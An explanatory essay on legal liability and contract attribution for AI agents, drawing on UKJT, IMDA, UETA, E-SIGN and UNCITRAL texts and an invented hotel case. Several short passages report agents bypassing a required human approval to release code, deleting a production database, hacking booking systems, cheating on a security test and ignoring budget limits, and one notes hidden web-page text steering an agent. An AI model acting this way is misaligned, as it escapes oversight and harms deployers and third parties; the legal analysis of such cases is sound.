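# Who Is Legally Bound When an AI Agent Makes a Commitment or Causes Harm

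## AI agents, the companies behind them, and the two questions the law asks

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Companies use agents to buy supplies, answer customers, write code and update databases, and private users have them book restaurants and flights. Any of these jobs can go wrong and cost somebody money, and some end in what looks like an agreement, which the other side will want to enforce. English and American law do not treat the agent as a person, so a court cannot order it to pay or to carry out the agreement. The court must either treat the agent's act as that of a person or company, a step lawyers call attribution, or leave the loss with whoever suffered it.

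Most of the rules for doing this are much older than AI, and very few disputes about AI have reached a judge, as Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* Lawyers therefore rely on expert documents, and two from 2026 matter most.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led body chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026. Six barristers drafted the statement, which sets out how existing English private law applies when AI causes unintended harm. It does not bind any court, but English courts have cited and followed the taskforce's earlier conclusions on cryptocurrency, according to *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), a notice from Fountain Court, the chambers of one of the drafters.

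The other document, IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), is a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. It records the views of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, who met between March and May 2026, on how private law (mainly Singapore's) deals with agents. The IMDA paper binds no court either, and it makes no specific policy recommendations. The group included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta as well as academics and law-firm partners. The paper does not represent their employers' positions, but their participation is relevant when reading its discussion of what model developers should be responsible for.

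### Three features that matter for liability

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The IMDA group picked out three features because each affects who might be held responsible for a loss. Autonomy is how much a system does between instruction and outcome without a person stepping in, which depends partly on whether people approve the steps along the way or only look at the result. Planning means breaking a goal into smaller tasks, choosing how to do them, and trying another way when one fails. Action means changing something in the world, usually through tools, which are pieces of ordinary code that let the model query a database, make a payment or click through a website. For example, an agent can send an email itself, while a chatbot that only drafts one leaves a person to send it.

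The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a person who asks an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent picks a destination, looks for rooms within a budget, buys the flights through a web browser and saves the boarding passes. The hotel may have its own agent, and the two agents then settle the room and the price with hardly any human involvement.

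An example with a worse outcome came up in the Singapore discussions. An agent had fixed a bug in a company's code. The head of engineering had to authorise any release into the live product, but he was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way round the approval requirement and released the fix anyway. All three features contributed to this. No person intervened between the instruction and the result, the software could change its plan when it hit an obstacle, and it had tools that reached the live system. Without any one of these, the fix would not have been released that night.

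Older software gives lawyers less trouble because it follows rules that a programmer wrote. The same input produces the same output, and a court can ask what the programmer intended. A modern AI model learns its behaviour from data, and the people who train it often cannot explain a particular output. Most agents combine the two, so their tools are predictable, but the model's choice of which tool to call, and what input to give it, is much less predictable.

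American definitions are similar. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a 2026 bill, covers programs that use an AI model to plan, act and use tools, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, emphasises independence, describing agents as systems that interact with their surroundings with little or no human oversight. All these definitions allow for degrees of independence, and someone decides how much an agent has. A company that gives an agent a web browser, a payment card and permission to delete records has made such a decision, and some members of the IMDA group thought that this might mean accepting the risk of unintended behaviour.

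### From model developer to third party

Several companies are usually involved in one agent. The model developer trains the AI model the agent runs on. Other firms supply the tools or a platform for building agents, and another may assemble the parts and sell the finished product. A vendor is any company that supplies an agent, or the model inside it, under a contract, so a model developer that sells access to its model is also a vendor. The deployer is the business or person that uses the agent for its own purposes. A third party is someone the agent affects who has no contract about the agent with the deployer or any vendor.

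Lists of these roles differ in detail. The IMDA paper lists seven, and separates deployers, which use agents for a business, from end users, who are individuals. The UKJT statement uses a list from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that also includes suppliers of training data and hosting. One company can fill several roles at once, as when a model developer sells its own assistant directly to the public.

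Courts face a difficulty because different companies in this chain hold the knowledge and the control. Model developers choose the training data and shape the model's general behaviour, but they know little about where it will be used. A deployer knows what job it has given the agent but can do little about the model's underlying behaviour. The Law Commission gives the example of a hospital system that uses AI for diagnosis. The healthcare provider can stop using the system at any time but may have had little say in its design. The firm that prepared the data for adapting the model to medicine has no contact with patients, but it may have had a large influence on what the system tells doctors.

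Even this account may be too simple. Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, objects that most discussion of AI liability assumes a straight line from developer to deployer to user. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who says that when an agent hands its task out to thousands of subagents, no person can easily reconstruct who or what did which part. That is a problem of proof more than of principle, because the companies are still there but the link between one company's conduct and the loss is missing.

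### Why nobody can sue the software

An entity needs legal personality to owe money, own property or be a defendant. Human beings have it, and so do companies. A company has no physical body, but the law gives it legal personality, and it has a registered name, a bank account and directors who can receive a claim form. Neither English nor American law gives AI legal personality. The Law Commission concludes that nobody in England and Wales can sue or prosecute an AI system, so a person or company must be held accountable for it. The UKJT statement also starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality, as Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains. For the United States, *Operational Agency* (2026) classes AI as property, with no rights or duties.

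A judgment against an AI agent would also have no practical value, because the agent owns nothing. Companies now offer digital wallets from which agents can make payments, but the money belongs to whoever filled the wallet. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) makes the point in its title. Some lawyers have raised the possibility of giving AI systems legal personality, which the Law Commission calls potentially radical. Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky representative, wants to rule this out and is introducing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot serve as a shield from criminal liability, as James reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

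A "liability gap" arises when the agent cannot be held liable and no person is liable in its place. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. In the first, the company that ran the agent is known but denies responsibility for conduct it neither directed nor foresaw. AB 316, a California statute in force since January 2026, partly addresses this problem. According to Srinivasan, it stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the second, there is no company to find because the deployer has dissolved, died, hidden its identity or never existed as a legal person, so barring that defence does not help.

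The Law Commission points out, though, that a gap in liability is not always a defect. People and companies cause plenty of harm for which nobody has to pay, for instance when everyone involved took proper care. The Commission suggests asking whether a given gap is unsatisfactory in view of what liability is for. The IMDA group named four relevant considerations, which often conflict: holding people to their obligations and accountable for their faults, compensating victims, discouraging harmful conduct, and not stifling new technology.

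### Is there a contract, and who must pay for harm?

When an agent does something costly, lawyers must answer two separate questions: whether there is a contract and with whom, and who must pay for the harm.

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. The parties take on its duties by choice, and a party that breaks its promise generally has to pay even if it was careful. Under the rule of privity, a contract generally binds only the parties who made it, and only they can enforce it. If a vendor guarantees to a deployer that its agent will never touch other people's computers, a stranger whose computer the agent damages ordinarily cannot sue on that guarantee. He may be able to sue if the vendor and the deployer meant the term to benefit people like him. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 generally lets an outsider enforce such a term unless the parties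 intended otherwise, and American law gives a similar right to "intended beneficiaries".

Tort law has no such boundary, because its duties come from the law and not from agreement. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, that entitles the victim to a remedy. The most important tort for AI agents is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to be careful towards them. Drivers owe this duty to other people on the road. The claimant must also show that the defendant fell below the standard of a reasonable person in its position, that this failure caused the loss, and that a reasonable person could have foreseen that kind of loss. In the classic British case, *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had fallen ill from ginger beer with a snail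 in the bottle. She had no contract with the manufacturer, but the House of Lords held that a manufacturer could owe a duty of care to the person who finally drank its product.

Damages are the money a court orders one side to pay the other, and the amount depends on whether the liability is for breach of contract or for a tort. Contract damages aim to put the claimant where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise, while tort damages aim to put the claimant back where it was before the wrong.

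The two 2026 documents cover the two questions unevenly. The UKJT statement covers duties under existing contracts and in tort, but Whittaker, who sat on its expert group, lists the formation of contracts by AI among the subjects it leaves out. The IMDA group discussed contract and negligence at some length but only briefly considered agency law, the rules on when one person can bind another. Whether an agent's order or promise binds the business that deployed it therefore depends mostly on the older cases and statutes.

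### An invented hotel

In this invented case, four things go wrong when a hotel company deploys an agent to handle purchasing, guest messages and bookings. The company got the agent from a vendor, which built it on a model from another company, the model developer.

- Event A: The hotel instructs the agent to buy 500 lamps at up to $40 each. The agent orders 5,000. Each lamp is within the price limit, but the order comes to $200,000 instead of $20,000.
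- Event B: A guest complains, and the agent replies with a promise of a $900 refund that hotel policy forbids.
- Event C: The agent deletes the hotel's booking database, and the hotel loses $300,000. The vendor's terms cap damages at one year's fees, which are $24,000.
- Event D: The agent enters a stranger's server without permission. Repairs cost the stranger $150,000.

The lamp seller and the guest both deal directly with the hotel, and both will say that the hotel has bound itself, so Events A and B begin with the contract question. The answer decides both who wins and how much they can claim. If the agent's message binds the hotel, the guest can claim the full $900, but if it was only a careless statement, the guest can claim at most the money lost by relying on it, which may be nothing.

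In event C, the hotel and the vendor undoubtedly have a contract. They will argue about who bears the loss, which depends in large part on the contract's terms. The stranger in event D has no contract with anyone in the chain and has to rely on tort law.

Similar events have already been reported. The IMDA paper mentions a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite safeguards. Farrar recounts that New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners they could lawfully take a cut of their workers' tips, although nobody at City Hall had written that answer. For event D, a case similar to the hypothetical was reported within months. The Singapore group's main test case involves a user whose agent hacks into a cloud provider while trying to get her a place in a popular class. By August 2026, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) had reported on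 an Australian who asked his agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else out. A month earlier, agents from OpenAI had got onto the internet while trying to cheat on a security test and had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

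## How a contract made by software binds a person

When the hotel's agent orders 5,000 lamps instead of 500, the seller will claim a contract worth $200,000. A court in England or the United States would test that order much as it would test one from a human purchasing manager. It would look for an offer, meaning a proposal that is definite enough to enforce and that its maker is ready to stand by, and for the other side's acceptance. Each side must also give something of value (here, lamps and money) and intend the deal to have legal force.

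A shop that lists a lamp at $40 is usually only inviting orders. The buyer's order is the offer, and the shop accepts it by confirming the order or sending the goods. So the hotel's agent made the offer, and nobody at the hotel knew what was in it. If the law required someone there to have had the number 5,000 in mind, there would be no contract.

Courts judge whether a person intended to make a contract from outward conduct. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), an English case about a racehorse trainer who bought the wrong kind of oats, Mr Justice Blackburn explained that a buyer is bound if his behaviour would lead a reasonable person to believe he agreed, whatever he privately meant. American courts take the same view. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), Virginia's highest court made a man sell his farm for $50,000 although he insisted he had signed as a joke over drinks.

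This test can also protect someone whose software makes an absurd promise. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes how a man got a General Motors dealer's chatbot to accept one dollar for a new car and call the deal legally binding. No reasonable buyer would think the dealer meant it. The test may not protect a buyer whose software orders 5,000 lamps at the listed price, because hotels sometimes buy in bulk and the seller may see nothing odd.

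But conduct counts against the hotel only if it is the hotel's conduct. The seller saw a message written by software, so the court still has to attribute that message to someone.

### The American statutes

American judges were attributing computers' acts to companies well before any statute covered the point. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), an insurer's computer reinstated a driver's lapsed policy after an accident, and the insurer tried to avoid being bound. A federal appeals court held the insurer to the policy, reasoning that the mistakes were those of the company's staff and the computer had only followed their directions. That reasoning fits less well when an agent arrives at the number 5,000 by itself.

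The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model statute that the Uniform Law Commission drafted for American states to adopt. It defines an "electronic agent" as any program or automated tool that somebody uses "independently to initiate an action" or to respond to what the other side sends or does, with no person checking or stepping in. The definition does not depend on how the program works, so an agent built on a language model seems to fit it as well as a simple script that reorders stock. The law firm Proskauer thinks that today's agents arguably qualify.

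Under Section 14 of UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms, in the words of Massachusetts's version (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*). A person can also form a contract with an electronic agent, for instance by doing something they are free to refuse to do and know will make the software complete the sale, as in an ordinary online checkout. Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to whatever law would otherwise govern it, so it removes the objection that no human was watching but does not settle what the parties agreed.

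Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributed to a person if it was that person's act. The other side may prove this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure such as a password worked. Under the official comment, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent. The lamp seller would show that the order came through the hotel's account and that the hotel had set the agent to work there. The effect of the order depends on the context, including any earlier agreement between the two businesses.

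According to Proskauer, 49 states and the District of Columbia have adopted UETA, with minor variations. The exception is New York, whose own statute on electronic signatures neither provides for electronic agents nor prohibits them, so a New York court might turn to federal law. UETA applies only if both parties have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances, and a hotel that gives its agent a browser and a payment card will have trouble denying that it agreed.

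The federal statute is the E-SIGN Act of 2000, which covers interstate and foreign commerce and generally gives way to UETA in states that have adopted it. Its definition of an electronic agent is nearly the same as UETA's. Under E-SIGN, a contract does not fail solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN does not define "legally attributable". According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, electronic agents can clearly bind people under this clause, but courts have room to decide when.

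A court could apply several tests under those words, such as whose account and card the agent used, who gave the instruction, or whether the instruction allowed the purchase. For 500 lamps, all three tests attribute the order to the hotel. For 5,000 lamps, the first two still do, but the third does not because the instruction did not allow the purchase. If a stranger had hidden text in a web page that made the agent order lamps, only the first test would attribute the order to the hotel. Lawyers disagree about whether agency law's rules on authority supply the missing test.

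Section 9 gives little guidance, since it essentially attributes an act to a person if it was that person's act. UETA's drafters explained more in their notes, writing that the actions of machines which people program and use "will bind the user of the machine", and that the necessary intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine". Proskauer finds two weaknesses in this. First, programming and use were once much the same decision, but now a developer programs the model and a customer uses it, and their interests can differ. A developer could, for example, make an agent favour a partner shop with worse prices. Second, the drafters assumed that a tool has no will of its own, although they accepted that more autonomous software might come.

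The problem of the partner shop seems more pressing, at least when that shop is suing. The shop paid to influence the agent's choice, which gives a court some reason to doubt that the purchase expressed the user's intention at all. An ordinary seller has done nothing to influence the choice and cannot know why the agent made it.

### A model law from the United Nations

The most direct answer to the attribution question is in the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. The UN General Assembly recommended this one to all states that December, and UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with an official guide.

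Under Article 5, which resembles section 14 of UETA, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed or intervened in its formation. The Model Law covers software whether or not it always gives the same output for the same input, so it includes AI models.

Article 7 sets the rule for attributing the system's actions to a person. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act it is, for example in a framework contract or by joining a platform whose rules contain one, that procedure governs. Otherwise the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent attribution.

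It may still be unclear who "uses" an agent when several companies are involved in it. The guide looks for the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and the action, who benefited, what the contract was for, and what is customary in the trade or between the parties. The hotel deployed the purchasing agent, set the price limit and would have received the lamps. The vendor can influence how the agent behaves, but it gets its fee however many lamps the hotel buys. Nearly all the factors point to the hotel, which did not need to know about the particular order.

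A harder case would be a travel platform whose single agent finds guests for hotels and rooms for guests. Hotels and guests both use the agent and benefit from it, but the platform controls its parameters. An agreed procedure would matter a great deal there, and the guide expects platform rules to supply one.

Article 7 only identifies the person to whom an output is attributed. UNCITRAL treats liability as a separate question, so the article leaves the consequences to other law, including the law of mistake. Agency law still applies, since the person using the system may be doing so for somebody else. The article also does not affect any claim the user may have against the company that supplied the system. The drafters considered adding a rule on how to determine the state of mind of a party whose software acted alone, and one suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances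 in which the party put it into operation. They left the matter to judges instead.

No state appears to have enacted the Model Law so far, but the evidence is thin. UNCITRAL's (2026) status overview, issued on 1 September, lists enactments of its older model laws, the latest from 2022 on identity management, but has no column for this one. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a text meant to make it easier for Commonwealth countries to adopt the newer UNCITRAL laws, including this one. Kern, in *From Code to Consent*, sees a need for the Model Law in cross-border supply chains, because each country's own solution creates an obstacle for companies that let AI issue contractual declarations.

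### England and Singapore

England has no equivalent of section 9 or article 7, but its judges reach a similar result through the outward-conduct test. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a driver took a ticket from a car park's automatic machine. Lord Denning reasoned that the owner made the offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and that the customer accepted it by using the machine. It did not matter that the owner knew nothing of this driver, because he showed his intention by setting up the machine. In *Software Solutions Partners v HMRC* (2007), the High Court extended the idea to insurance, holding that insurers could make contracts through software that brokers used, without anyone at the insurer looking at the individual policy. In 2021, the Law Commission advised that English law could accommodate contracts performed by computer code without new legislation.

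The parking machine, however, offered everyone the same price list, written by its owner, whereas an AI agent may quote a price that no person chose.

Under Singapore's Electronic Transactions Act 2010, a contract is not invalid for lack of human review, but the courts decided whose intention counts when programs trade with each other. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency platform led trading programs to exchange coins at about 250 times the market rate. The platform argued that the programs were like legal agents, so anything they "knew" counted as their users' knowledge. Gilbert + Tobin explains that the courts rejected this comparison because the programs were deterministic, meaning that they did exactly what their code prescribed. The judges treated them as mere machines and looked at the programmer's state of mind.

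This supports the tool view, the position that an agent's acts are its user's acts, but the support is weaker for software that is not deterministic. No programmer at the hotel, the vendor or the model developer thought about 5,000 lamps. An English or Singaporean court could still look at the hotel's decision to use the agent, as Lord Denning did with the car park, and that seems the more likely approach. A seller cannot tell what kind of software placed an order, and the test protects the seller's reasonable belief.

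### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The closest American appellate ruling on agents built on language models concerns computer access, not contracts. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an assistant that shops on Amazon's website for its users, relying mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking statute. In August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, lifted an order that had kept the assistant off the site. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's main reasoning that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It followed that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

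The judges limited their decision to the meaning of "access" on the facts before them and warned against reading it more broadly. They expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other contexts, including tort, and observed that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on how to ascribe responsibility for such agents. The decision therefore does not settle who is bound when an agent makes a contract. It does show that appellate judges are willing to apply the tool view to a modern agent, and a lawyer in a contract case could cite it to argue that if the user does the browsing, the user presumably does the buying too.

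According to a footnote in the opinion, Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms of service with its own users. That protection depends on the users' agreement to the terms, and an agent may be the one that clicks to accept them.

### When the agent clicks "I agree"

Suppose the lamp shop's checkout page has a box marked "I agree to the terms of sale", and one term requires a buyer that refuses delivery to pay a quarter of the price. The agent ticks the box, and the hotel later refuses 4,500 lamps costing $180,000. If the term is part of the contract, the hotel owes $45,000 unless it can successfully challenge the charge as a penalty. Without the term, the seller must prove its actual loss, which may be much smaller if other customers want the lamps.

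American courts usually require a website to give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms and the customer to do something that unambiguously shows assent, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022). The customer does not have to read the terms. In *Berman* the notice failed because it was in tiny grey type with links that did not look like links. English law also requires reasonable notice, and more of it for unusually harsh terms. In *Parker-Grennan v Camelot* (2024), the Court of Appeal held a lottery player to online terms that she had accepted by clicking.

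Both parts of the American test, notice and assent, are awkward to apply to an agent. Type size and colour matter because people overlook text, but software may read the whole page, including text that no person would notice. The agent may therefore have had full notice of the terms when the hotel had none. The click is a clear enough sign of assent, but it counts as the hotel's only if the agent's act is attributed to the hotel.

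The seller has the stronger argument, at least against a business. Section 14 of UETA covers contracts whose "resulting terms and agreements" nobody reviewed. The hotel could have told its agent to show it any terms before accepting them. Because it chose not to, it is in much the same position as a customer who ticks the box without reading the terms. The seller can also rely on *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), in which a company sent software robots to query a database every day and received the terms of use with each answer. A federal appeals court held the company to those terms, largely because the company admitted that it knew what they were. A hotel whose agent visits a shop once has no such knowledge, so the case is weaker support for holding the hotel to the shop's terms.

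Consumers have a more promising reply, which is that the standard terms are unconscionable, meaning so unfair in how they were imposed and in what they contain that a court will not enforce them. Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, thinks that agents strengthen this argument. Courts have usually rejected it online because the customer had a chance to read the terms and went ahead, but a person whose agent went through the checkout never saw the page. Patel still expects judges to be reluctant, since the terms themselves are no harsher than before. The argument is also weaker when the customer chose the agent precisely to avoid looking at checkout pages.

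It may also be unclear which terms apply. Patel points out that a single purchase can involve the terms of the shop, a marketplace, the agent platform and a payment company. Some of these may have changed between the user's instruction and the agent's click. A household agent told to replace a water filter might choose an equivalent product whose terms turn the purchase into a recurring subscription. A court would have to decide whether the user assented through the instruction, the standing settings or the agent's click. The argument that the user agreed to a subscription looks weak if the instruction counts, because the user asked for one filter, and much stronger if the click does. Patel advises companies to decide in advance which event counts and to keep a dated copy of the terms in force at that moment.

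The European Union may settle part of this by legislation. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, is not yet law and would apply a year after coming into force. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the Irish law firm William Fry, describes the proposed rules for software that makes contracts for consumers. On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a certain price), or none. If the consumer chose confirmation, the agent would have to present the key information before the consumer commits. Even a consumer who chose to confirm none would keep all the usual consumer rights.

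The proposal also addresses the partner-shop problem. If the agent's provider receives payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and obtain the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting the consumer chose. These protections would not help the hotel, because it is not a consumer.

### Two agents bargaining in ordinary language

Businesses have used computers to trade with each other automatically for decades. Typically, the two companies first signed an agreement on what each type of message meant, including whether it was an offer, and their systems then exchanged purchase orders and confirmations in fixed formats.

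When agents negotiate in ordinary sentences, it can be unclear whether their messages form a contract. Suppose the hotel's agent asks whether the shop could manage $36 a lamp for 500, and the shop's agent replies that $36 is fine with delivery in March. The hotel's message might be an offer or only an enquiry. If it was an offer, English law would probably treat the reply as a new offer, because an acceptance must match the offer and the reply added delivery in March. Under American law on sales of goods, a definite acceptance can form a contract even if it adds terms, unless the sender makes it conditional on agreement to them. The same messages might therefore create a sale in Ohio but leave the parties still negotiating in England.

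Courts can handle this by asking how a reasonable business in the hotel's position would have read the exchange, as they do with careless emails. Gilbert + Tobin notes that the complete digital record may make this easier than it is with people. The parties can avoid the dispute by agreeing beforehand that only a message in a set form, such as a numbered order confirmation, will bind either of them.

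The underlying disagreement is about where the user's intention comes from when the agent chooses the terms. Gilbert + Tobin describes two academic answers. Lauren Scholz of Stanford argues that vague instructions do not show enough intention to support a promise, and would treat algorithms as "constructive agents" so that parts of agency law could fill the gap. Another commentator, Oliver, thinks this is too complicated. He argues that anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts has, by doing so, made an open offer to contract on whatever terms the program proposes, so a judge never has to ask what the software believed.

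Oliver's version fits the outward-conduct test well, since the other side sees only an agent that appears free to deal. Its weakness is that it binds the user to "whatever" the agent agrees to. A hotel that sets a limit of $40 has not agreed to pay $90, and the theory holds it to $90 only because the seller does not know about the limit. But sometimes the seller will know. Gilbert + Tobin cites a study in which agents shopping for mobile phones routinely disclosed their users' private budgets despite instructions not to. The agents also paid substantially more than the user's maximum about one time in ten, and nearly one in five when the budget was mid-range. If the hotel's agent reveals the $40 limit and then agrees to $90, the seller can hardly say that it reasonably believed the hotel had consented.

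## Whether agency law applies, and whose promises an AI agent makes

A hotel may set a limit of $40 and then discover that its software has agreed to $90. Buyers, brokers and managers have always sometimes exceeded their instructions too, and agency law developed to decide which of their deals the employer must honour. But judges made those rules for people, and some of them depend on things that software lacks, so the software industry's use of the word "agent" is not enough to make them apply.

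### How one person binds another

American courts often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship in which one person (the agent) agrees to act on behalf of another (the principal) and under the principal's control, and the principal agrees to this. The agent owes the principal loyalty, which means putting the principal's interests first. English law is similar on all these points.

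Suppose the hotel sends a human assistant to buy the 500 lamps. She has actual authority to do what she reasonably believes the hotel wants, based on what it has told her. That covers buying 500 lamps and probably settling a delivery date, but not buying 5,000. If she stays within her authority, the contract is between the hotel and the seller, and she is not a party to it.

If a hotel's assistant exceeds her authority when making a deal, the hotel may still have to honour it because she had apparent authority. This rule protects a seller who reasonably believes that the assistant is allowed to make the deal, provided the belief comes from something the hotel itself did. In *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a property company let one of its directors act as managing director although it had never appointed him. He hired architects, and the English Court of Appeal made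 the company pay their fees.

An agent's own assurances that it has authority are not enough to bind the principal. In *Armagas v Mundogas* (1986), a shipping company's manager falsely told the other side that head office had approved a three-year charter. The other side knew that he needed this approval, and the House of Lords held that the charter did not bind the company.

A principal can also adopt an unauthorised deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The hotel would ratify the order for 5,000 lamps if it learned the facts and then kept the goods. It could not ratify a tenth of the order and reject the rest.

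If the deal does not bind the hotel, the seller can sue the assistant. Anyone who claims to act for someone else implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so. In *Collen v Wright* (1857), a land agent agreed to let a farm on terms that the owner had not allowed, and the tenant recovered his losses from the agent's estate. The assistant is also liable for her own torts, even those she commits while doing her job.

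### Testing the rules on software

Software does not agree to act for anyone in the way a human assistant does, since she can refuse the job or resign. Control is less of a problem. The hotel can restrict what its agent may do and switch it off, which gives it more control than it has over an employee, although it cannot predict how the agent will behave within those limits. The main obstacle is that the definition of agency requires two persons. A 2006 comment in the Restatement, written when programs were much simpler, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Under that comment, a malfunction has the same legal consequences as that of any other instrument, even if nobody anticipated it.

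Deborah DeMott, a law professor who was the Restatement's sole Reporter (its chief drafter), applies the same view to today's agents in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). She regards an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", and not as the common-law agent of either. Mik agrees in *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), a review of DeMott's article. Mik argues that the software's technical complexity and ability to work alone make no legal difference, because legal capacity comes from a legislator's decision, not from computing power. The Ninth Circuit's description of Perplexity's shopping assistant as a tool is consistent with this view, though the court was interpreting a computer-access statute.

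The choice between agency law and the tool view can decide who pays. Suppose a hotel sends an assistant with no job title on a single errand, and she mistakenly orders 5,000 lamps from her own phone. The hotel has done nothing to suggest to the seller that she may buy in bulk, so the order does not bind it, and the seller can sue only her. If software makes the same mistake on the same errand, the tool view treats the order as the hotel's own act. The hotel must then take the lamps or pay damages, unless the seller knew or should have known that something was wrong.

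Agency law limits the principal's liability partly because there is another person to sue. If a court applied that limit to software, the seller would lose the claim against the hotel and get nothing in exchange, since an AI agent has no money and cannot promise that it has authority. DeMott similarly warns against borrowing selectively from agency law, because its terms then lose the rules that give them meaning. Holding the hotel liable may seem harsh, since it gave a clear instruction in both cases, but between the hotel and the seller, only the hotel could have set a limit the software could not break.

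Ratification likewise becomes largely unnecessary under the tool view. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a business owner who honoured the wrong prices his AI software had quoted to customers. If a salesman had quoted those prices without authority, the owner would have been ratifying the sales. Under the tool view, the quotes were the owner's from the start, so he had nothing to ratify and could not have refused to honour them merely because he had never approved the prices.

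DeMott does see one use for agency law, when a company presents a tool to the public as able to deal on its behalf. Apparent authority and the related idea of apparent agency could then serve as "anchor points for liability". Customers cannot see the company's instructions to its software, so the company should not be able to rely on them.

Mik has two objections to applying apparent authority. First, if the software is a tool, its user is already responsible, so the doctrine is unnecessary. Second, apparent authority assumes that the customer sees two parties, a representative and the company behind it, and Mik doubts that someone using a shopping bot on Amazon's website would distinguish the bot from Amazon. The doctrine fits even less well when the software works in the background, or when two AI agents deal with each other and no person is there to believe that either has authority.

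Mik seems right about the ordinary case, in which a customer sues the company that runs the software. Apparent authority may still be useful when one company presents the tool to the public and another uses it. Many hotels belong to local owners who pay a chain to use its name. If the chain's website offers guests a booking assistant that the local owner runs, the tool view makes the owner responsible for the assistant's promises. A guest who thought she was dealing with the chain would need some version of DeMott's argument to hold the chain to them.

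Others would keep more of agency law. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would treat AI systems as "non-personal agents" whose conduct the law attributes to identifiable people and companies. They argue that judges infer intention from conduct, or impute one person's intention to another, depending on the rule's purpose, and have never looked for it inside someone's head. On their view, a court could treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for one purpose without deciding whether the software has a mind.

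A court could attribute an AI agent's acts to a person or company through agency law, employers' liability, the statutes on electronic agents, or the rules on when a company answers for its staff. These routes usually lead to the same defendant but can produce different results. The order for 5,000 lamps binds the hotel under the electronic-agent statutes if a court treats it as the hotel's act, but under agency law only if the software had actual or apparent authority. A court that adopted Gervais and Nay's approach would still have to choose among these routes.

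### Agency law as a list of things that go wrong

Lawyers can also use agency law without applying it to software. It is a long record of what happens when people hand tasks to others, and much of it concerns problems that users of AI agents now have.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction does not specify which platforms the agent may use, what it must report, when it must ask permission, or whether it may delegate to other agents. Agency law has default rules on these questions for human agents. They must interpret instructions as the principal would reasonably want, must report important facts, and usually may not delegate without permission.

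The usual ways of enforcing those answers are weaker with software. Principals pay human agents commissions, check up on them and sue disloyal ones. Kolt argues that these methods may not work on systems that make decisions at great speed and scale that nobody can interpret, and calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activity visible and to allocate liability for it.

Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, are more optimistic about engineering. They use agency law to identify harms that software engineers should prevent by their own methods. AI agents do much of their work through application programming interfaces (APIs), fixed sets of requests that one program accepts from another. If the hotel's payment provider rejects any order above $25,000, an agent using its API cannot spend $200,000 on one order, whereas a human assistant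 with a company chequebook could. Desai and Riedl consider such controls arguably stronger than the ways the law disciplines human agents.

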